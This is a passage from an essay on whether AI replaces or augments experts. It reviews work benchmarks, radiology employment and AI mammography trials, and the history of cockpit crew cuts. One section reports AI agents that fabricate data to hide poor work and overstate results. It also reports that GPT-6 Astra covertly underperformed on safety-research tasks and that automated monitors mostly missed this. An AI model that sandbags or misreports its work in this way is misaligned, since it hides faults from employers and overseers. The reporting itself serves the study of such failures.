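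OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average over a researcher's whole job would hide that difference, much as exposure scores do.

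Naam uses these figures to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do at work. He estimates that the best model at the start of September had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure. That is 133 times the 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times the 9 minutes implied by Google's. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

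Naam's METR figures are extrapolations from other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam addresses. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, which also appears in how success changes with task length. If OpenAI's agents succeed on about half of three-hour tasks and 80 percent of 12-minute tasks, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Task length would then predict success less well than other factors, such as how clear the assignment is.

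METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

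### Comparing the product with a professional's

In two benchmarks, people compare an AI's finished work with a professional's. One is OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, which covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version wins or ties. The best model at launch scored just under 50 percent, and OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Newer models have probably scored higher.

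An 83 percent score means graders preferred the professional's work in only about one case in six. It does not measure how bad the AI's work was in those cases. Each task comes with a brief and reference files, and the original test allowed one attempt, with no questions or revisions. Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research group Epoch AI conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can automate a profession end to end.

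In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the AI research firm SemiAnalysis make the opposite complaint, that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP because AI's effects are so uneven. Their rival benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest on it. The benchmark is a sensible way to track the best models, but it is a poorer guide to work in general because it leaves out sectors such as government and real estate.

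AI agents score much lower on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with Scale Labs from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent attempts each project from start to finish. Three evaluators then compare its work with the paid professional's and decide by majority whether a client would accept it as at least as good. They agree 94.4 percent of the time, according to Scale Labs.

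When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports that the newest models automate substantially more freelance work than their predecessors. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the July results.

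Even a low pass rate can be worth money. Suppose a client tries the agent first, checks the result and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the freelancer costs *w*, the agent's run costs *r* and the check costs *v*, trying the agent first pays when

*p* × *w* > *r* + *v*

The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. At a pass rate of 2.5 percent, trying the AI first saves a client money only if running it and checking its work cost less than $15 per project. At 16.1 percent, the limit rises to about $97. This increase matters more to clients than it might seem to, as long as they can recognise failures cheaply, but freelancers would still do most of the projects.

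The index covers only work that a client can specify in advance and accept as a file. Many of the projects also require good visual output, such as 3D models and video, which may partly explain why its results differ from GDPval's.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the models' work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions.

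In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

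A model that meets 65 percent of the standards may have done less than two-thirds of the work, because the remaining standards may be the hard ones. Even if a task had ten equally hard standards and the model had an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about once in 74 attempts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

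In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also tested whether models could do original AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. The test covers only one method, and nobody can reuse it once the answer is in the training data.

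### What people still supply

In each of these tests, people do part of the work before the AI starts or after it finishes.

| Measure | Latest result | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | About one working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | Full instructions and an automatic check |
| GDPval | 83% wins or ties (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | A brief and reference files |
| Remote Labor Index | 16.1% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | A client's finished specification |
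| Epoch's staff tasks | 65% of standards met (October 2026) | The assignment, examples and a reviewer |

Experienced workers know things about their projects that nobody has written down, so they would finish METR's tasks sooner than the people METR timed, who had no more background than the AI did. METR therefore compares its time horizons with the work of a new hire or a freelancer rather than an experienced employee. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, because of their quality or because they broke the project's conventions.

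Some of this gap will close as firms write down more of their conventions and agents learn to find the information themselves. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and takes about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

Unclear instructions are probably harder to deal with. Before an agent or a freelancer can attempt a project, somebody has to turn a client's vague wish into a defined task. For a data scientist, that means choosing the business question, which is often the most valuable part of the job. A benchmark author does this before the test begins, so even if AI systems scored 100 percent on everything after it, the work would still depend on an expert for this step.

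Benchmarks also score a failed task as zero, but at work a failure can cost far more than doing nothing. A person or firm is responsible for a faulty structural drawing, and the loss can be many times the fee. Such failures may be too rare for a test to find. If a system completed 240 projects without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If each disaster cost $1 million, the expected loss would be up to $12,400 per project. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 projects without a disaster.

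*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an older study, compared 48 human workers with four AI agents on tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing and design. Workers who used AI for some steps of their own workflow were 24.3 percent faster, while those who handed over the whole task and then checked and repaired the result were 17.7 percent slower. The workers chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The agents working alone were 88.3 percent faster than people and cost over 90 percent less, but their work was worse. The reason for the slowdown is still useful today, because it shows that checking and repairing an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves.

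### Failures that look like finished work

The cost of checking depends heavily on whether an agent reports its own failures. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 20 wrong. If it flags all 20, staff redo those and send out the other 80 unread. If it flags only 15, staff have to check all 85 jobs marked as finished to find the 5 faulty ones. At $50 a check, that costs $4,250, or $850 per fault found. If the agent flags 19, finding the one remaining fault costs $4,050, so checking is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than that. Better reporting therefore removes part of the expert's remaining work, just as better performance does.

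Current models don't reliably report their failures. Wang and colleagues found that agents often hid poor work by making up data. In Epoch's research test, the models overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of a pilot experiment is another example, although misinterpreting a result and concealing a failure call for different remedies.

OpenAI's November announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, so the decline was not general. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that employers can reduce the problem with fairly little effort, though they would still need to know how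 many omissions remain.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), also from OpenAI in November, reports that on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as AI capabilities research, but about 10 percent when they presented it as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it. The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

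Most employers don't do safety research, so this gap may never affect them. It matters for checking an agent's work because the loss of quality depended on what the work was for. A firm that estimates an agent's error rate by sampling its routine output could underestimate the rate for the work it cares about most. It would need to check each kind of work separately, which takes more expert time.

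### Conditions the scores leave open

To complete a workflow without a person, a system has to carry out a long series of steps, find the information it lacks and establish what the client wants. It also has to notice its own failures, avoid rare disasters and do all this for months while the business changes. METR's horizons are a good test of whether a system can complete a long series of steps. Epoch's staff tasks come closest to testing whether it can work from incomplete context. None of these measures follows an agent through months of the same job, and none has enough cases to estimate the rate of rare disasters.

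The tests also don't show whether an expert's check would improve the successful work. A reviewer might improve the 16 percent of freelance projects that Fable 5 passed or might only add cost, and whether to keep the check depends on which. The tests don't account for firms that reorganise their work to suit AI either, for example by writing stricter specifications, running several attempts or splitting off the parts that AI does reliably. These changes could make AI more useful at work than its scores on tasks written for people suggest.

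Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that AI can't yet do, and AI's average score could stay well below 100 percent even as staff do a smaller share of the work.

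## Radiology, where AI spread and employment grew

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a machine-learning conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't hire as many radiologists as they want. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since narrowed his forecast to image analysis and expects radiologists to work with AI.

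On image analysis, Hinton was partly right. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all its cleared medical AI devices. Deena Mousa gives these figures in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) and tries to explain why the jobs survived. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says the pessimists mistook the task of reading scans for the whole job.

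### Jobs, pay and vacancies

| US radiologists | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Jobs, 2025 | 28,700 |
| Projected jobs, 2035 | 29,600 (up 3%) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $420,860 |
| Average income, 2025 | $571,000 (up 9% in a year) |
| Open job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 for over 60 days |
| Residency places offered, 2025 | 1,208 (a record, up 4% in a year) |

The job counts and median pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* page. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape study for average income and the recruiting platform RadBoard.io for job postings. Mousa is the source for residency places, the training posts new specialists must complete.

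Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Total American employment grew at a similar rate, rising 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Official counts of radiologists don't make the trend clear. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 radiologists, radiologic tech workforce stats to know* reports a count of 31,960 from the Bureau's May 2023 survey, while the Bureau now gives 28,700 for 2025. The two numbers come from different series, so the gap needn't mean that jobs disappeared, but it's a good reason not to base an argument on small changes in either.

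The evidence on pay is clearer. Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so the real gain was closer to a tenth. The latest rise, of 9 percent, suggests that the shortage has worsened recently.

The official projection of 3 percent growth is weak evidence that AI won't replace radiologists, because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau writes that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It also assumes that supply and demand will balance, so it doesn't project shortages. Under the same assumptions, it expects jobs for health practitioners who diagnose or treat patients to grow by 9 percent, three times as fast as jobs for radiologists.

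### Why hospitals kept hiring

Huang and Herpfer favour the explanation that radiologists do much more than read scans. Radiologists also consult other doctors, supervise examinations, teach, and in some cases carry out procedures. The evidence usually cited is a study of staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012, which found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images.

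That number probably understates reading for most radiologists. A commenter on Mousa's article points out that the total includes meals and personal time, and that much of the remainder was teaching and interventional radiology (treatment guided by imaging), which many radiologists don't do. Talking to colleagues took about 18 percent. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, read 150 to 200 studies on each night shift for a decade. In a ten-hour shift, that is one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else.

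Even if reading takes only 36 percent of radiologists' time, automating it could eliminate many jobs without eliminating the occupation. If AI took over all reading and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 64 percent of today's radiologists, or about 18,400 people. If reading takes 60 percent of their time, hospitals would need about 11,500. Herpfer expects doctors to expand their other tasks instead, but that would require people to want and pay for that much more consulting and teaching.

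Radiology caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, and Mousa suggests that faster reading can create demand for more scans. The precedent is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT scans within a year. As hospitals went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Insured Americans had 60 percent more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

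The precedent shows that demand for scans can absorb a large gain in productivity, though scanners were also getting faster in those years and doctors were finding new uses for them, such as whole-body scans of accident victims. The recent growth is harder to credit to AI. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays a set fee for each scan, so saving reading time doesn't lower the price, and any effect on demand has to come through shorter waits. Only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, by one 2024 estimate, and in a 2025 survey only 19 percent of those who had begun to try it reported a high degree of success. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised the number of scans anyway.

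Limited tools are a better explanation for the period up to 2025. Most cleared models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60 percent of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of imaging. Accuracy also falls by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

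Radiology also has a long record of tools that did well in trials and badly in clinics. In 1998, the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Medicare paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of screening mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, the clinics that had adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68 percent. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that unmarked images were free of cancer. The software replaced no radiologists, but it was worth very little to patients, and Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

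### Who may read a scan

Rules about payment, approval and liability also keep radiologists employed, and would even if the tools were excellent. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The FDA's approval route is much harder for tools that work without a physician than for tools that assist one. To get a tool approved for use without a physician, a company has to show that it will reject images that are blurry, come from an unusual scanner or fall outside its competence.

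IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, passed FDA review in 2018. It may examine only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker covers the clinic's losses from wrong classifications if the clinic follows the instructions. Few other companies offer that, and malpractice insurers have started to write contracts that cover only interpretations a physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley offers a clause it calls an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Berkley and its competitors are concerned that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

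Medicare requires a physician to do the final read, but that read need not take much time. Rad AI's software writes the conclusions section of the report and saves radiologists close to an hour per shift while still complying with the rule.

### Why headcount is a weak test

The number of radiologists depends on how many doctors train to become one. If a career lasts 30 years, about 950 of the 28,700 retire each year. With 1,208 new residents a year, the number of radiologists grows by about 250 a year, or roughly 9 percent in a decade, close to the growth Herpfer reports. The calculation is rough, because earlier intakes were smaller and some radiologists train abroad. But it shows that the number could have grown at this pace whether AI raised demand for radiologists or lowered it somewhat.

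Vacancies hide a fall in demand in the same way. Employers have 28,700 radiologists and are advertising for another 7,469, so they want about 36,200. If AI cut the work by a fifth, they would still want about 28,900, and nobody would lose a job. Employers probably wouldn't fill every post they advertise, and some postings may be duplicates. But even if only half are real, demand could fall by more than a tenth before employers wanted fewer radiologists than they have.

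Radiologists also train for five or six years after medical school, so students who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would not have reduced the supply until several years later. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement is discouraging students now, which would worsen the shortage. But radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties, so the number of training places seems to limit supply more than a lack of applicants does.

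In a shortage like this, vacancies, waiting times and pay should react to AI before the number of jobs does. All the evidence on vacancies and pay points to strong demand, but none of it separates the effect of AI from that of an ageing population or a fixed supply of doctors. To do that, researchers would have to compare hiring over several years at hospitals that adopted AI and at similar ones that did not. In breast screening, they have made a similar comparison of workload by counting how much radiologists read with and without AI.

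### From two readings to one

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case, usually with colleagues, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. AI can therefore take over one of the two readings while a radiologist still does the other.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, the first large randomised trial of such a system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI, and 105,915 of them were included in the analysis. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those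 scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692), or about 1.15 per woman instead of just over two.

More detection is not always better, because some early cancers would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were still confined to the place where they began. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a more convincing measure, because it includes those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results, with 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women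 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not much worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and cleared healthy women equally often.

AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) summarises the MASAI trial as reducing radiologists' workload "without replacing them". Fredrik Strand, who led a similar Swedish study, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Strand's wording is more accurate because, although no radiologist lost a job to the trial, software replaced the second radiologist for most women in the AI group. Experiments in which radiologists only saw an AI's opinion, such as the one by Agarwal and colleagues, found no average gain, whereas MASAI also changed which mammograms radiologists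 read.

The design of Strand's study, ScreenTrustCAD, allowed a direct test of AI working alone. As Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women in Stockholm, without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

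| First reading by | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did and led to 47 percent fewer recalls. It counted as non-inferior because the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 15 percent of detected cancers, the limit they had set in advance. Radiologists would still have discussed the 3,162 mammograms that the AI flagged, about one in 18, but no human would have read the rest.

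Two radiologists and the AI together found 23 more cancers than the AI alone, but this took about 111,000 more readings and led to twice as many recalls. Screening programmes would have to decide whether that is a good use of scarce radiologists, and Dembrower and colleagues don't recommend triple reading. They say that if AI read alone, most mammograms would never be seen by a qualified physician, which raises questions about responsibility and about how new radiologists would learn.

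The largest study, PRAIM, followed ordinary practice in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged clearly normal mammograms and alerted radiologists who had judged a mammogram normal when the software rated it highly suspicious. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled a slightly smaller share of women.

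The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to other software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to correct for this. Their corrected estimate held up in several checks, but it depends on their having corrected for the right factors.

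PRAIM also offers rare evidence on what human review adds when an AI is confident. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists who read them anyway found 20 cancers. They also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. With two readings per mammogram at the study's average of 39 seconds each, that is about 170 hours of reading for each cancer found. Radiologists who read without AI found cancers almost twice as often in mammograms the software would have tagged normal (25 in 107,164). The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less watchful, though the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned.

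Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, which were 56.7 percent of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower.

Screening programmes have started to act on this evidence. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline now suggests letting AI decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, instead of always using two. Many programmes are also extending screening to younger and older women, so radiologists may spend the hours saved reading additional mammograms, with no loss of jobs.

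An AI system that works in one screening programme may need adjusting before it works in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32 percent and cancer detection rose by 17.7 percent. When researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, they had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed too much from the old ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for sorting cases, but "not as an autonomous replacement". Its search ended in December 2025, just before the final MASAI results.

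### From one reading to none

Regulators in Europe had already let software clear some scans alone. In April 2022 The Verge reported that Oxipit had obtained a CE mark, the European certificate that a device meets safety standards, for ChestLink. The software reports chest X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal and sends the rest to a radiologist. A CE mark is quicker and easier to get than FDA clearance, and hospitals don't have to use a product that has one. In Britain, behold.ai had clearance from 2020 to identify normal chest X-rays, but regulators still required a radiologist to review every decision.

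In September 2026 Vara announced the first such certificate for breast screening. Its software sorts mammograms much as in PRAIM, but it reports those it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist reads each of the rest. According to RT Medical, the certificate covers both two-dimensional and three-dimensional mammograms, and the software compares a woman's images with those from up to three earlier screening rounds. The certificate applies only to organised screening and excludes women with symptoms.

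A monitoring system called ATMON sets the threshold at each site below which a mammogram counts as normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment and daily performance, along with the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to full human reading. Vara compares this to an autopilot that returns control to the pilots, but radiologists, unlike pilots, are not watching while the software clears mammograms. A gradual decline would have to be found in the statistics, which may be slow to reflect missed cancers because these can take a year or two to become apparent.

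The published evidence for Vara's software doesn't directly test the mode that was certified. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists read every mammogram in the PRAIM study. The closest evidence is Eisemann and colleagues' calculation, which uses the radiologists' own findings to estimate what would have happened without them. Vara also hasn't named the body that assessed the software.

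Vara says its software is already used for more than half of Germany's screening programme, but that refers to the version that assists radiologists. The company expects no programme to adopt the autonomous mode "tomorrow", and MedTech Dive notes that the rollout will follow each country's guidelines and readiness. The certificate allows mammograms to go unread by a radiologist, but there are no published figures from any programme that does this.

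Wide adoption would save radiologists little work. Vara handles, by its own highest figure, 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it cleared 56.7 percent of them alone, radiologists would skip about 283,000 readings, at two per screening. At 39 seconds each, that is about 3,100 hours a month, or about 19 full-time jobs. Even if each reading took three times as long, the savings would be small for a country with thousands of radiologists. Normal mammograms are quick to read, and the time-consuming scans are mostly ones that software is not certified to report alone.

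In the United States, only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI has no second reading to remove, and removing the only one would violate Medicare's condition for payment. American clinics have instead used AI to add work. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI identifies women at higher risk and another radiologist reviews their mammograms. Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same gain as in Germany. Similar technology cut radiologists' readings by 44 percent in Sweden but increased them in the United States, mainly because the two countries started with different numbers of readers per mammogram.

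## The cockpit, where tools removed whole roles

In the 1940s and 1950s, the captain and first officer of a long flight could share the cockpit with a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Almost no airline employs anyone in those three roles today. Pilots have used autopilots for most of the history of airlines and are still in the cockpit and well paid, so people often cite the autopilot as proof that automation helps experts.

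### How a crew of five became two

*Going Solo* (Barnhart, 2009) describes the work of three crew members on aircraft such as the Boeing Stratocruiser. The radio operator tuned bulky equipment and reported the aircraft's position. The navigator worked out that position with charts, a sextant and arithmetic. The flight engineer sat sideways in front of a wall of gauges and watched the engines and other systems.

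| Role | What took over the work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Reliable voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Late 1950s and 1960s |
| Navigator | Radio beacons over land, then inertial navigation over oceans | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Digital monitoring of engines and systems | 1980s |

Inertial navigation shows how a machine can take over a whole role. Instruments inside the aircraft measure every acceleration. Adding up the accelerations gives the speed, and adding up the speeds gives the distance travelled. The system can therefore continuously calculate the aircraft's position from a known starting point, without star sightings or signals from the ground. Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, carried inertial navigation as standard equipment. The navigator's job was to work out the aircraft's position, so the role was no longer needed once the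 system did this.

Computers took over only part of the flight engineer's job. On the Boeing 757 and 767, they monitored the systems and warned the crew when something failed, but somebody still had to respond. The pilots' union complained that a two-person cockpit shifted much of the engineer's work to the pilots. That was partly true, and it matters for the augmentation claim because a role can disappear before machines do all of it, if the remaining work is small enough for a colleague to take on.

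### The dispute over the third seat

From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and two-person jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 followed. Unions resisted two-person crews. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 but had to fly the plane with a three-person cockpit crew until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. At another airline, Wien, a plan to cut the 737 crew to two led to a strike that lasted from 1977 to 1979.

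In August 1980 the FAA certified a larger jet, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. The following March, President Reagan appointed a task force to review that decision, under an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. The task force's conclusion was advice, though people often call it a ruling. Its three members held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and tried Boeing's 767 simulator.

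The union argued that a third person could help watch for other aircraft in crowded skies and take on extra work when things went wrong. Manufacturers replied that a third person would have so little to do that they would get bored and distract the others. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, sided with the manufacturers. They found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and thought the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could be too. Adding a third person, they wrote, "would not be justified in the interest of safety."

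McLucas and colleagues had good but not decisive evidence. Aircraft with two-person crews made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, and their safety record was at least as good as that of aircraft with three-person crews. But these aircraft were mostly smaller jets on shorter routes, and the researchers complained that the accident data were scattered and inconsistent. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

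By the end of 1978, Boeing was hedging by planning three different cockpit layouts for the 767, according to its note on the *767-300 Flight Deck*. After the task force reported, Boeing finished the first 30 aircraft with their original cockpits, then converted them for two pilots before delivery. TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767* describes how the Australian airline Ansett kept the flight engineer and had Boeing build a station for one. All the other customers took the two-pilot version.

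### Traffic grew, but only for the pilots

American airlines carried about 297 million passengers in 1980 and about 720 million in 2010. Over the same years, the FAA's count of people with an active US airline transport pilot certificate, which a captain must hold, rose from about 70,000 to about 142,000. Some of them fly business jets or have stopped flying, but the count is a reasonable guide to the trend in airline pilot jobs up to 2010, before a 2013 rule required copilots to hold the certificate too. Pay also held up. The median American airline pilot earned about $219,000 in May 2023.

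Demand for flying more than doubled, but this created no jobs for navigators because flights no longer needed them. If every long flight had still needed one, the growth would have created many navigator jobs.

Removing the other roles also explains little of the growth in pilots' jobs. *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, puts pilots and cabin crew at up to 13 percent of an airline's operating costs, excluding fuel and engines. On an airliner with two pilots and three cabin crew, the pilots account for about 67 percent of that, so one pilot accounts for at most about 4 percent of these operating costs. If removing a flight engineer saved a similar share and the airline passed all of it on, even a price elasticity of 1.5 would add only about 6 percent to traffic. Richer passengers, deregulation and more efficient aircraft probably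 did far more. Pilots gained because the market boomed while their own tasks still required them, and navigators would have gained too if their tasks had survived.

### Why two pilots remain

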